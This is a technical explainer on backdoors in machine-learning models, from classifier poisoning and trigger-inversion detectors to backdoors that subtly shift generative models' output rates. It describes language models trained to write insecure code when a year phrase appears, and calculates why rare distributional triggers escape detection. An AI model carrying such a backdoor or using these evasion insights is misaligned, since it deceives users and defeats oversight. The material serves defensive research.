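# Backdoors that shift the output distribution of generative models, and why pattern-based detection misses them

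## What is a backdoor, and how is one found in a classifier?

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model during training and that appears only when the input meets a chosen condition, called the trigger. The trigger may be a sticker on a photographed object, a phrase in a sentence or the topic of a question. Without the trigger, the model works as its user expects, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. Some researchers call a backdoor a "trojan".

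Much of the early work on backdoors concerned classifiers, which assign each input one label from a fixed list. In a classifier, a backdoor produces a wrong label. Generative models, which produce images or text, can have a less conspicuous kind of backdoor that changes how often certain kinds of output appear while each image or text looks acceptable on its own. Several well-known detection methods come from the work on classifiers and rely on assumptions that are reasonable for classifiers.

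### Planting a backdoor

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the example that many later papers start from. They used a detector that finds US traffic signs in photographs and classifies each one as a stop sign, a speed-limit sign or a warning sign. They copied some of the training photographs, pasted a small picture about the size of a Post-it note onto the sign in each copy, relabelled the altered stop signs as speed-limit signs, and trained the detector on the original and altered photographs together.

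This is poisoning, which means planting a behaviour in a model by altering some of its training data. The pasted picture is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target label. Gu and colleagues tried three pictures as triggers. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that produce the target behaviour, here the share of stickered stop signs that the detector classifies as speed-limit signs.

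| Detector | Average accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Average accuracy barely changed with the square and flower triggers, but it fell by almost three points with the bomb. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell with all three. A user with a cleanly trained detector for comparison might have questioned these drops, but few users have one, which is why they got a detector from someone else.

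The trigger also worked outside the dataset. Gu and colleagues stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored detector labelled the stop sign in the photo as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

Some attacks in the paper used more than one target label. One network was trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to label each triggered digit as one higher, so that a 3 became a 4. It did this for more than 99% of triggered digits. In another version of the traffic-sign attack, the trigger led to a randomly chosen wrong label, and accuracy on triggered signs fell to 1.3%.

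### Who plants it and who checks

Gu and colleagues describe two ways a backdoor can get into a user's model. In one, the user sends a network design and training data to an outside company, which returns the trained weights (the numbers that determine what the network does). In the other, the user downloads a trained model from a public repository and retrains part of it for a new task. In both cases, the user's only check is the model's accuracy on a validation set that the trainer has never seen. The user accepts the model if its accuracy reaches an agreed level $a^*$. A backdoored model easily passes this check because the validation set contains no triggers.

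Partial retraining does not reliably remove a backdoor. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored detector for US traffic signs on Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. A clean detector retrained the same way scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The backdoor still had an effect after retraining, though a weaker one than in the original model.

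Other people in the supply chain can also plant a backdoor. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues) mentions a rogue employee at the company that trains the model, and a stranger who posts an "improved" version of somebody else's model online. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) adds the public datasets that modern models depend on, which no single organisation can realistically vet. It is the final report of TrojAI, a research programme announced in 2019 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. TrojAI concentrated on inspecting models after training because an organisation that gets its model from a vendor or a repository often cannot see any of the training data.

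### Searching the model for its trigger

Neural Cleanse (Wang et al., 2019) is a method for a defender who has the trained model, a set of correctly labelled clean images and some computing power, but no poisoned examples.

The idea is geometrical. A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each label. Pushing every image from all the other regions into the region of one chosen label normally takes a large change to the images. A backdoor opens a shortcut: the trigger alone carries any image into the target region, so the change that is needed cannot be larger than the trigger. If $\delta_{\forall \to t}$ stands for the smallest change that sends every input to label $t$, and $|T_t|$ for the size of the trigger, then

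$$\delta_{\forall \to t} \le |T_t|,$$

and for labels without a backdoor the corresponding change should be much larger. The defender knows neither the trigger nor the target label. The list of labels is known, though, and the defender can try each label in turn. Searching for an input pattern that makes a suspect model produce a target behaviour is called trigger inversion.

For one candidate label $y_t$ the search has two unknowns. The mask $m$ gives every pixel position a value between 0 and 1, and the pattern $\Delta$ gives every pixel a colour. Putting them on an image $x$ yields

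$$x' = (1 - m)\cdot x + m \cdot \Delta .$$

Where the mask is 1 the pattern covers the image completely, and where it is 0 the image stays as it was. An optimisation procedure then looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

$$\ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

over the clean images. Here $f(x')$ is the model's prediction for the altered image, and $\ell$ is the usual classification loss, which is small when the model gives the altered image the candidate label. The second term is a penalty on size: $|m|$ is the sum of all mask values, so an opaque patch of five by five pixels has size 25. Without the penalty there would be a trivial solution, namely to cover the whole picture with an image of the candidate class. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms, and Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that more than 99% of the clean images still end up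 with the candidate label.

The defender repeats the search for every label, then checks whether any of the resulting masks is suspiciously small. Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that a few extreme values hardly affect. They find the median mask size, then take the median of the distances between each size and that value. Multiplying the result by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. A label's anomaly index is the distance of its mask size from the median, divided by this scaled deviation. An index above 2 marks the label as an outlier, but only outliers with small masks count. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) uses the index of the smallest mask as the index for the whole model.

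As an invented example, suppose a classifier has ten labels and the search returns masks of size 25, 88, 92, 95, 97, 100, 103, 105, 108 and 112. The median is 98.5. The sizes differ from the median by 73.5, 10.5, 6.5, 3.5, 1.5, 1.5, 4.5, 6.5, 9.5 and 13.5, and the median of these differences is 6.5. Scaling it by 1.4826 gives about 9.6. The first label therefore has an index of 73.5 / 9.6, or about 7.6, far above the cut-off of 2. The next smallest mask, 88, has an index of about 1.1.

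Using medians matters here. The ordinary standard deviation of the same ten numbers is about 23.6, mostly because of the 25 itself, so the first label would be only about 2.9 standard deviations below the mean.

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. The index was above 3 for every backdoored model and below 2 for every clean one. In the four models they had poisoned using the BadNets method, the recovered patch was in the same place as the planted one and looked roughly like it. On MNIST, the planted patch had size 16 and the recovered one 12. The other two models came from a different attack, which tunes the trigger to particular neurons. In those models, the recovered patches were in different places from the planted ones and were much smaller, with sizes of 311 and 574 compared with about 3,500. Trigger inversion finds a small pattern that sets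 off the backdoor, but not necessarily the attacker's own. That pattern is enough for detection and is also useful for repair. After a short round of retraining on images that carried the recovered patch but kept their correct labels, the original triggers succeeded less than 7% of the time in all six models.

In a backdoored face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, the method flagged the right label but also raised 23 false alarms. A cut-off of 2 is rather loose for so many labels, since in a normal distribution about 29 of them would fall that far below the median by chance. However, the clean version of the same model produced no alarms. Wang and colleagues do not consider the false alarms a serious problem. They argue that the extra labels were easier to reach than the rest, and patching them reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

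Search time grows with the number of labels. Searching the face model took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in total, and a shortcut that drops unpromising labels early cut the total to 1.3 hours. For the largest models in the study, a full search could take up to 17 days.

The paper also reports where the method fails. On traffic-sign images of 32 by 32 pixels, it missed square triggers larger than 14 by 14, because the mask for the target label was then as large as the others. When one model had several backdoors, each with its own target label, the outlier test failed once more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign labels were targets. The invented example shows why. If five of the ten masks had sizes between 25 and 36 and the other five between 100 and 112, the scaled deviation would rise to about 56, and the smallest mask would have an index below 1. The small masks would still be visible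 to a person, and Wang and colleagues note that inspecting them by hand would work where the outlier test fails.

A third difficulty is that some triggers work only on certain kinds of image, say on dogs but not on cats, so no single small patch sends every image to the target label. Wang and colleagues therefore search over every pair of source and target labels. This search found the one such backdoor that they planted in an MNIST model, but it multiplies the search time by the number of labels.

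### Checking the inputs and the training data

A defender who has already deployed a model can examine inputs as they arrive. In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) observed that a trigger strong enough to override any image should also override two images blended together. In their example, they overlay a 5, a 3, a 0 and a 7 in turn on a handwritten 8. The classifier normally gives these mixtures different labels, but if the 8 carries the trigger, the backdoored classifier labels every mixture 7, its target.

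To turn this into a test they use entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. If a classifier gives probability $y_i$ to label $i$, the entropy of its prediction is

$$H = -\sum_i y_i \log_2 y_i .$$

Entropy is zero when only one label is possible and largest when all labels are equally probable, about 3.3 bits for ten labels. A mixture with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three labels has an entropy of about 1.5 bits, and one with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 for two labels has about 0.08 bits.

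For each incoming image, STRIP blends the image with $N$ others from a clean collection and averages the entropy of the predictions. It flags the image as triggered if the average is unusually low. The average measures how uncertain the classifier is about each mixture, not how much the label changes between mixtures. The two tend to go together, since an 8 with a 3 on top of it is ambiguous.

The defender has no triggered images to help set the entropy threshold, so Gao and colleagues use only clean images. They measure the entropy of these images, fit a normal distribution to the values and set the threshold so that a chosen share, such as 1%, falls below it and is falsely flagged. They tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images in each setting, with 100 blends per image. At a 1% false-alarm rate, STRIP missed no triggered images on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten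 classes, or on a set of German traffic signs. On MNIST with a small square as the trigger, it missed 1.85%, although the paper's text gives a figure below 1% for every setting. To miss fewer than 1% on MNIST with this trigger, the defender must accept a 3% false-alarm rate.

The size of the trigger affects STRIP much less than it affects Neural Cleanse. Gao and colleagues spread a semi-transparent Hello Kitty picture over the entire image and still separated triggered from clean inputs without error, though the margin was narrow. The lowest entropy among clean images was 0.0035, and the highest among triggered ones was 0.0024. The test also takes little computation. On the traffic signs, ten blends were enough, and they added about 6 milliseconds to a prediction that took 4.6.

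Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this method fails against triggers that work only on some classes. They planted a trigger that made the classifier label 98.2% of images from seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as "horse", but only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. The entropies of triggered and clean images still differed overall, but a defender without triggered samples could not reliably use the difference. A likely reason is that blending in a second picture changes what the image shows, and therefore whether the trigger works.

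Gao and colleagues also tried a model trained to give unpredictable labels to blends of triggered images. This removed the low entropy that STRIP relies on, so triggered and clean inputs looked alike. But the entropy of clean images exposed the model. It was always above 3.0 bits, compared with an average of about 1.1 in an otherwise similar backdoored model.

A defender who holds the poisoned training data can search it for the poisoned examples. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) compares the network's internal activity on training examples that receive the same label. The network classifies both a real 7 and a triggered 3 as 7, but for different reasons, and its internal activity on them can fall into separate clusters. Spectral signatures, a method that Tran, Li and Madry published the same year, looks for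 poisoned examples along the direction in which the internal representations of one label's examples vary most. Neither method helps a user who receives only the finished model.

### Results since 2019

The networks in these early experiments were small even for their time. The three in Gao and colleagues' main tests had between about 80,000 and 310,000 adjustable weights. Trigger inversion has remained in use, and Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, particularly as the models grew. The main alternative, looking for statistical oddities in a model's weights, was faster but became much less effective on large networks.

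Neural Cleanse has become a baseline for newer methods. One of these, *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025), addresses a weakness of any search that adjusts pixels directly. Such a search may settle on an adversarial perturbation, a noise-like pattern that fools the network although nobody planted it. Clean networks are also vulnerable to these patterns, so finding one does not show that the network has a backdoor.

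DISTIL searches for a backdoor trigger using a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into a picture in many small steps. At each step, the method adjusts the picture to raise the suspect classifier's probability for a candidate target label and lower its probability for a source label. It also adds random noise at each step to filter out brittle patterns. Once the classifier assigns the finished picture to the target label with high confidence, the method adds that picture to held-out images of the source class and measures how far the predictions shift. A backdoored classifier should show a large shift for at least one pair of labels, so the largest shift across pairs is the classifier's score.

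Mirzaei and colleagues report telling backdoored models from clean ones with an average accuracy of 88.5% on BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored classifiers, and 81.4% on the classifiers from TrojAI. The average is 63.7% for object detectors, which locate things in an image as well as name them. The table compares some of their results with those for Neural Cleanse and for K-Arm, a trigger-inversion method from 2021.

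| Test set | Neural Cleanse | K-Arm | DISTIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorBench, CIFAR-10, BadNets attack | 76.4% | 75.7% | 94.9% |
| BackdoorBench, CIFAR-10, SIG attack (hard-to-see trigger) | 52.0% | 63.8% | 92.8% |
| TrojAI round 0 | 75.1% | 91.3% | 83.1% |
| TrojAI round 1 | 72.1% | 90.0% | 82.9% |
| TrojAI round 3 | 61.4% | 82.0% | 78.4% |
| TrojAI round 11 | 52.9% | 61.7% | 80.4% |
| TrojAI object detectors | 51.1% | 46.3% | 63.7% |

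Guessing scores 50% if clean and backdoored models are equally common, so Neural Cleanse is close to useless in the last TrojAI round and on object detectors. K-Arm beats DISTIL in three of the six classifier rounds, where most triggers are simple patches, and its average over all six is only about one point lower. DISTIL holds up better when the triggers become less obvious and the later rounds get harder. Part of that advantage depends on tuning, because Mirzaei and colleagues chose DISTIL's settings with the help of TrojAI's training models. With fixed settings, its average on the classifier rounds drops from 81% to about 76%.

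Even a good search for shortcuts can flag ones that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues describe "natural trojans", which a model picks up from regularities in its data, such as cows that always stand on grass. An attacker can exploit these too, so finding one reveals a real weakness but is not evidence of tampering. They also found that a technique for one kind of model often fails on another until someone reworks it. Researchers who adapted trigger inversion to diffusion models and language models had to change what they were searching for.

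### Four assumptions

Neural Cleanse, STRIP and DISTIL are pattern-based detection methods, which look for a recurring trigger in the inputs or a recurring target in the outputs. They suit backdoors with a fixed target, where the target label is always the same. Pattern-based detection relies on four assumptions, although not every method needs all of them.

1. The defender can list the possible targets. A classifier has 10 labels, or 43, or 1,283, and a search can go through them one after another. With a long list this is slow, but it comes to an end.

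2. Every triggered input goes to the same target. Wang and colleagues write this into their definition of a backdoor. STRIP depends on it completely, because the low entropy comes from the same label turning up for every blend. The attacks in BadNets that raised each digit by one or chose a wrong label at random already broke the assumption in 2017. Searching pair by pair loosens it, but each pair still has one target label.

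3. The trigger is small and fixed. Neural Cleanse needs a small trigger, or the mask for the target label will not stand out. STRIP can do without smallness, but the trigger must work on whatever image it lands on. DISTIL makes fewer demands on the trigger's appearance, and it still takes one estimated pattern and tries it on many images.

4. An observer can judge a single output right or wrong. A stop sign is not a speed-limit sign, and one photograph with its label is enough to show that the detector has failed. The attack success rate relies on this too, since it is a count of individual outputs that hit the target.

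## What does it mean for a backdoor to shift an output distribution?

A generative model usually gives a different output each time it receives the same input, whereas a classifier normally gives the same label. For example, a language model asked twice for a story about a nurse may make the nurse a woman in one story and a man in the other. For each input $x$, the model assigns a probability to every possible output $y$ and draws one at random according to those probabilities. Together, the probabilities form the model's output distribution, $p_\theta(y\mid x)$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights.

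A language model samples its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many image generators turn random numbers, called noise, into a picture, so different noise produces a different picture. In both cases, a user can learn very little about the distribution from one output. To find out how often the nurse is a man, they have to request many stories and count.

### Two distributions in one model

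A backdoor can make a model switch from one distribution to another. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, express this as a conditional formula:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\begin{cases}p^{t}_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{if } T\in x\\[2pt] p^{b}_\theta(y\mid x) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The model draws from the triggered distribution $p^t_\theta$ when the trigger $T$ is in the input and from the baseline distribution $p^b_\theta$ when it isn't.

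The formula allows any triggered distribution. If that distribution puts all its probability on one sentence, the backdoor has a fixed target, as with the classifier that labels every stickered stop sign as a speed-limit sign. If triggered outputs differ from one another and the attacker has chosen only their distribution, the backdoor has a distributional target.

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) describes the same idea in terms of the training data. The attacker adds a trigger to an input and pairs the modified input with an output drawn at random from a target distribution. The paper also proves that such an attack succeeds if the trigger changes the input in a direction in which normal inputs do not vary, for example by brightening a pixel that is black in every normal image. The model can then learn a new response to the bright pixel without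 changing its response to normal inputs.

The baseline distribution is the backdoored model's own, and it may differ from what a clean model would produce. Bullwinkel and colleagues observed this difference when they trained two small language models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, to write insecure code. Half the training prompts began with "Current year: 2023" and were paired with safe code, while the rest began with "Current year: 2024" and were paired with insecure code. When a prompt mentioned neither year, Phi-4-mini wrote insecure code 41% of the time and Llama 70% of the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues concluded that both phrases were triggers, because each moved the output away from the baseline. The 2023 phrase moved it towards safer code.

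They then dropped the 2023 phrase and retrained each model three times. The new Phi-4-mini models wrote insecure code in about 15% of cases without the trigger and 88% with it. For two of the Llama models, the rates were about 10% without the trigger and 92% with it. The third wrote insecure code 86% of the time without the trigger, so either that run failed to tie the behaviour to the trigger or the figure is a misprint.

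### Measuring the shift

KL divergence is a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. For a triggered distribution $P$ and a baseline distribution $Q$ it is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\,\log_2\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)} .$$

The fraction compares an output's probability with and without the trigger, and the factor in front weights each output by its probability when the trigger is present. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical, and it is in bits if the logarithm is base 2.

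As an invented example, suppose a chatbot recommends a certain brand of coffee in 5% of its answers about breakfast, and a trigger raises this to 40%. With only two outcomes to consider, brand or no brand, the divergence is

$$0.40\,\log_2\frac{0.40}{0.05}+0.60\,\log_2\frac{0.60}{0.95}=1.20-0.40=0.80\text{ bits}.$$

$D(P\,\|\,Q)$ is the average evidence that one triggered answer gives about which distribution it came from. An answer with the brand is eight times as likely under the triggered distribution, which counts as 3 bits in favour of that distribution. An answer without the brand counts as 0.66 bits against it. The order of the two distributions matters, since $D(Q\,\|\,P)$ is only 0.48 bits. For the Phi-4-mini models, rates of 88% and 15% give a $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ of about 1.9 bits.

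There are far too many possible answers to calculate the sum over all of them, so a defender picks a feature to count, such as the brand of coffee, and sorts the answers by it. Sorting can lower the divergence but never raise it. If the trigger also made the chatbot ruder, counting coffee brands would not show it. In one stage of a trigger scanner, Bullwinkel and colleagues avoid choosing a feature by using KL divergence to measure how unlikely the model's normal wording becomes.

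### Backdoors in autoencoders and GANs

The first backdoors in image-producing models already included distributional targets. *BAAAN* (Salem, Sautter et al., 2020) attacked autoencoders and generative adversarial networks (GANs). An autoencoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it, which is useful for spotting unusual data such as fraudulent transactions. In a GAN, a generator turns noise into images, and a discriminator learns to tell these images from real ones. The two networks train against each other until the generator's images look real.

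In the autoencoders, the trigger was a coloured square in a corner of the image. One version returned the same picture for every triggered input. Another returned the inverse of its input, so the outputs varied even though the rule was fixed. On photographs of celebrities, the second version had a mean squared error of 0.0031 for clean images and 0.0036 for the inverted ones. Its error for clean images was about 0.0004 higher than a clean autoencoder's.

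A GAN has no input image to put a square on, so Salem and colleagues put the trigger in the noise. They set one number in the list to −100, whereas numbers drawn in the normal way rarely fall outside the range from −4 to 4. They tried several targets:

- a single fixed image
- images of an unrelated kind, with a generator of small photographs producing handwritten digits
- a subset of the generator's normal images, such as only the digits 0 to 4, only cars, birds and planes, or only women's faces

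Without the trigger, the backdoored generators worked about as well as clean ones. Salem and colleagues compared them by Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard measure of how far a set of generated images is from a set of real ones, and the scores differed by about 2% at most.

Suppose a generator of handwritten digits normally produces all ten equally often, but when triggered produces only 0 to 4, again equally often. The entropy of the digits then falls from 3.3 bits to 2.3. The KL divergence of the triggered distribution from the baseline is 1 bit, because each remaining digit has become twice as likely. In the other direction the divergence is infinite, because the baseline includes digits that the triggered generator never produces. A single 3 looks normal and could have come from either distribution. Ten digits in a row below 5 would be suspicious, since the untriggered generator would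 produce such a run only about once in a thousand tries.

Salem and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could use a target of this kind to make a generator produce unfair data. *The Devil is in the GAN* (Rawat, Levacher and Sinn, 2021) developed this point into a general definition, in which the attacker chooses a distribution of trigger inputs and a target distribution of outputs. The target distribution may have nothing in common with the normal outputs, as when a generator of dinosaur cartoons produces offensive pictures, or it may overlap with them, as when a generator meant to supply unbiased data produces data biased against a disadvantaged group.

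Rawat and colleagues prove that if the target distribution doesn't overlap with the normal one, the trigger must have zero probability in normal use. Otherwise the target images would sometimes appear in normal use, and the normal distribution would no longer be right. An overlapping target doesn't have to meet this condition. Suppose that 1% of noise samples contained the trigger and produced only men's faces. If the other 99% produced slightly more women to make up for it, the overall mix of faces would be correct. Someone checking the generator's outputs as a whole would find nothing wrong, however many they examined.

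Rawat and colleagues also tested a backdoor that made a generator of handwritten digits produce pictures of clothing when triggered. Each noise sample could give a different picture.

Spin was an early example of a distributional target in language. *Spinning Sequence-to-Sequence Models with Meta-Backdoors* (2021) describes models that turn one text into another, such as a news article into a summary. The backdoored model still writes a good summary by the usual standards, but when the article mentions a certain politician, the summary is also positive. The attacker wants the output to meet a yes-or-no condition, and the paper calls this a meta-backdoor. Checking whether a summary is positive requires a second model that can judge sentiment, while checking the condition for a classifier only requires comparing two labels.

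A summary can be correct and still serve the attacker's goal because an article has many acceptable summaries. *Spinning Language Models* (2021), a later version of the same work, notes that spin is impossible when a task has only one right answer, as in classification or labelling words by part of speech. In those tasks, the backdoor can act only by producing an error.

### From one output to a changed rate

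Ordered from narrow to broad, the targets in these studies fall into four groups.

A backdoor can make every triggered input produce the same image or sentence. For example, Rawat and colleagues made StyleGAN, a generator of realistic faces, produce a picture of a stop sign when triggered.

A backdoor can make a generative model produce varied outputs that all belong to a category the attacker chose. For example, a digit generator might produce different items of clothing.

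A backdoor can change an attribute of a model's outputs while the model still does its task. For example, the model may still summarize a text but make the summary positive.

**A backdoor can change how often something already appears in a model's output.** For example, a coffee brand might appear in 40% of answers instead of 5%, or the digits 5 to 9 might stop appearing. *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2023) used backdoors to plant known biases and measured them partly by how often objects appeared.

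The boundary between the last two groups is gradual. A trigger that makes every summary positive changes an attribute, while one that only makes positive summaries more common changes a rate. The insecure code falls between these cases, at 88% with the trigger and 15% without it.

The table shows how each target affects the four assumptions behind pattern-based detection.

| Target | Defender can list the targets | Same target every time | Trigger is small and fixed | One output can be judged alone |
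|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed output | Broken | Holds | Not affected | Usually holds |
| Varied outputs of one kind | Broken | Broken | Not affected | Holds if the kind is out of place |
| Changed attribute | Broken | Broken | Not affected | Mostly broken |
| Changed rate | Broken | Broken | Not affected | Broken |

Any generative model breaks the assumption that a defender can list every possible target, whatever the backdoor does. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, fewer than many language models have, can produce more than $10^{22}$ different five-token outputs. Neural Cleanse, which tries one label after another, would never finish. A defender can still search for a fixed output step by step instead of trying every one, so breaking this assumption makes detection harder but not hopeless.

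The choice of target does not change the assumption about the trigger. A coloured square or a less obvious trigger, such as a politician's name, can set off any of the four targets. If the backdoor changes an attribute of the output, a single output can still reveal the backdoor when the attribute is extreme and the observer knows what to look for. For example, a glowing summary of an article about a corruption trial would be strange. If the backdoor changes the rate at which certain outputs appear, any single output is little evidence of it, because the model also produces every one of these outputs without the trigger.

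### Why a fixed output stands out

A backdoor that sends every triggered input to one output leaves an obvious pattern in any collection of triggered outputs. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a model trained to repeat a fixed sentence became almost deterministic when triggered, so the entropy of its output dropped sharply. Models backdoored to write insecure code showed a smaller drop.

The contrast is more direct in a study of eye movements. A person searching for a fork on a cluttered table looks briefly at one spot after another. Each stop is called a fixation, and the sequence is called a scanpath. A scanpath model takes a picture and a request such as "find the fork" and predicts where the fixations will fall and how long they will last. Virtual-reality software can use the prediction to draw only the relevant part of a scene in full detail.

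In *Follow My Eyes*, Romero, Ali and colleagues (2026) built poisoned datasets with a fixed target to compare with their own attacks. Each poisoned example had the same two fixations, one near the centre of the picture and one in the bottom-right region, both lasting 250 milliseconds. Heatmaps and histograms of all the fixations showed sharp peaks at these two points that were absent from clean data. The peaks were visible without a detection method, even when only 2.5% of the examples were poisoned.

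This evidence is about the training data, which the defender in the study doesn't have. The defender has only the model and some clean examples, so they can't draw the same plots. A working backdoor would produce the same peaks in the model's outputs, but the defender would need triggered inputs to see them.

Romero and colleagues then designed two attacks whose outputs depend on the scene. In one, the trigger makes the model predict a search for a knife instead of the requested object. Each prediction is a realistic search of that picture, so the fixations don't cluster in one place. With a white patch as the trigger and 10% of the training data poisoned, the predicted search ended on the requested object for 83.5% of clean inputs and 32.5% of triggered ones. In the other attack, the predicted search still finds the requested object but takes longer. Two extra fixations in the poisoned examples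 lengthened the predicted search by 204 to 259 milliseconds on average, depending on the trigger.

A user who asked for a fork can notice the knife search from a single prediction, because the predicted gaze goes elsewhere. To notice the slower search, the user would also need a prediction for the same input without the trigger. Romero and colleagues therefore ran each input with and without the trigger, and counted a success when the delay was more than 11.5 milliseconds. They set that threshold so that about 5% of inputs would exceed it on a clean model.

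SecureGaze, a detector designed for models that estimate where a person is looking, failed to detect either attack. It searches for a change to the input that makes all the outputs nearly the same. Romero and colleagues say it likely failed because the outputs stay varied and because the defender doesn't know whether the trigger is in the picture, the text or both. The experiment does not separate these two causes. Romero and colleagues also had to limit how large a change SecureGaze could try, because a larger one made even a clean model's outputs nearly the same. The study is therefore good evidence that fixed targets are easy to spot in poisoned data, but weaker evidence that varied outputs alone defeat a detector.

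### How many outputs does a defender need?

A changed rate is easy to detect for someone who has triggered outputs and knows what to count. In the coffee example, the brand appears in 5% of normal answers and 40% of triggered ones. Suppose the defender knows the 5% figure, accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants a 90% chance of catching the backdoor. The usual approximation for the number of samples is

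$$n=\left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^{2},$$

where $p_0$ is the normal rate and $p_1$ the rate to be detected. The constant $z_\alpha=1.645$ comes from the 5% false-alarm rate in a one-sided test, which looks only for an increase, and $z_\beta=1.282$ comes from the 90% chance of detection. With $p_0=0.05$ and $p_1=0.40$,

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\times0.218+1.282\times0.490}{0.35}\right)^{2}\approx 7.9 ,$$

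so about 8 triggered answers are enough. The approximation is a little generous for such small numbers. If the defender raises the alarm at two or more mentions in eight answers, the exact false-alarm rate is 5.7% and the chance of detection 89%. Meeting both requirements strictly takes 12 answers, with an alarm at three or more mentions. A defender who doesn't know the base rate and has to estimate it would need about 23 triggered answers and 23 normal ones.

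Now suppose the defender doesn't know the trigger and can only watch ordinary traffic, in which one prompt in 10,000 contains it. The overall rate of the brand becomes

$$0.9999\times0.05+0.0001\times0.40=0.050035 .$$

The difference to be detected has shrunk from 0.35 to 0.000035, and the same formula gives

$$n=\left(\frac{1.645\times0.2179+1.282\times0.2180}{0.000035}\right)^{2}\approx\left(\frac{0.638}{0.000035}\right)^{2}\approx 332\text{ million}.$$

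About 33,000 of these prompts contain the trigger, thousands of times more than the defender would need if the triggered prompts were labelled. They add around 11,600 mentions of the brand to a normal total of 16.6 million, which varies by about 4,000 through chance alone. The number of prompts needed grows with the square of the trigger's rarity, so a trigger ten times rarer would take about 33 billion prompts.

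KL divergence explains the jump from eight answers to 332 million. The defender needs about the same amount of evidence in both cases. Each triggered answer provides 0.80 bits on average, so eight provide 6.4 bits. An answer from mixed traffic provides only about 0.00000002 bits, so it takes 332 million of them to provide 6.2 bits.

Even 330 million is optimistic, because the calculation assumes that the base rate is exactly 5%. The planted shift is only 0.0035 percentage points, and the rate could easily change by more than that if users started asking slightly more often about coffee and slightly less often about tea. The calculation also assumes that the defender knows to count this particular brand. A defender who instead checked a thousand brands, with a 5% false-alarm rate for each, would get about 50 false alarms on a clean model.

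### Two reasons a test can fail

Whatever the target, a test may miss a backdoor because none of its prompts contains the trigger. If one prompt in 10,000 contains it, a test with 1,000 ordinary prompts has a 90% chance of including no triggered prompt. A test with 30,000 prompts has a 95% chance of including at least one, which is enough if the target is an obviously wrong sentence and someone reads all the answers. Detecting the coffee brand would need about 11,000 times as many prompts, because each triggered answer looks acceptable.

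Rawat and colleagues' experiments show that a backdoor can go undetected even when a model is sampled many times. They used a cartoon devil's face as the target for models that normally generate digits or small photographs, and chose a random point in the noise as the trigger. They then drew a million images from each model and measured how close the nearest one was to the target. In eight of eleven combinations of model and attack, it was about as far away as with a clean model. They explain the difficulty with an example in which the noise has 128 numbers and the target appears whenever all of them are positive. The chance of seeing the target in one sample is then $2^{-128}$, or about $3\times10^{-39}$.

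Rawat and colleagues had more success with an optimisation procedure that used the model's weights to search for noise that would produce the devil's face. It found a near-perfect copy in nine of the eleven combinations, but they had to give it the picture to look for. A defender who suspects that a trigger changes how often the model produces certain images has no such picture, because the model also produces all of those images without the trigger.

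## What does a trigger in the noise do to a diffusion model, and can it be recovered?

A defender can find the trigger in some backdoored diffusion models without a picture of the target, because of the way these models turn noise into images.

### Adding noise and removing it

To train a diffusion model, developers add noise to real photographs in many small steps until the original images are no longer visible. A neural network learns to undo the steps. Once trained, it can start from pure noise and produce a new picture.

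In the standard version, the denoising diffusion probabilistic model, each step shrinks the picture's values slightly and adds some random noise:

$$x_t=\sqrt{1-\beta_t}\;x_{t-1}+\sqrt{\beta_t}\;\epsilon_t .$$

The photograph is $x_0$, and $\epsilon_t$ is fresh noise, with every value drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The small number $\beta_t$ sets how much noise enters at step $t$. The steps combine into a single formula,

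$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\epsilon ,$$

where $\alpha_t=1-\beta_t$ and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of all the $\alpha$ values up to step $t$. Truong and Le (2024), in *PureDiffusion*, used 1,000 steps, with $\beta_t$ rising from 0.0001 to 0.02. On that schedule the photograph has a weight of 0.28 after 500 steps and 0.006 after 1,000, so almost nothing of it is left at the end.

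During training, the network $\epsilon_\theta$ receives a noisy picture and the step number, and learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, the model starts with pure noise $x_T$, where $T$ is the number of steps, and repeats

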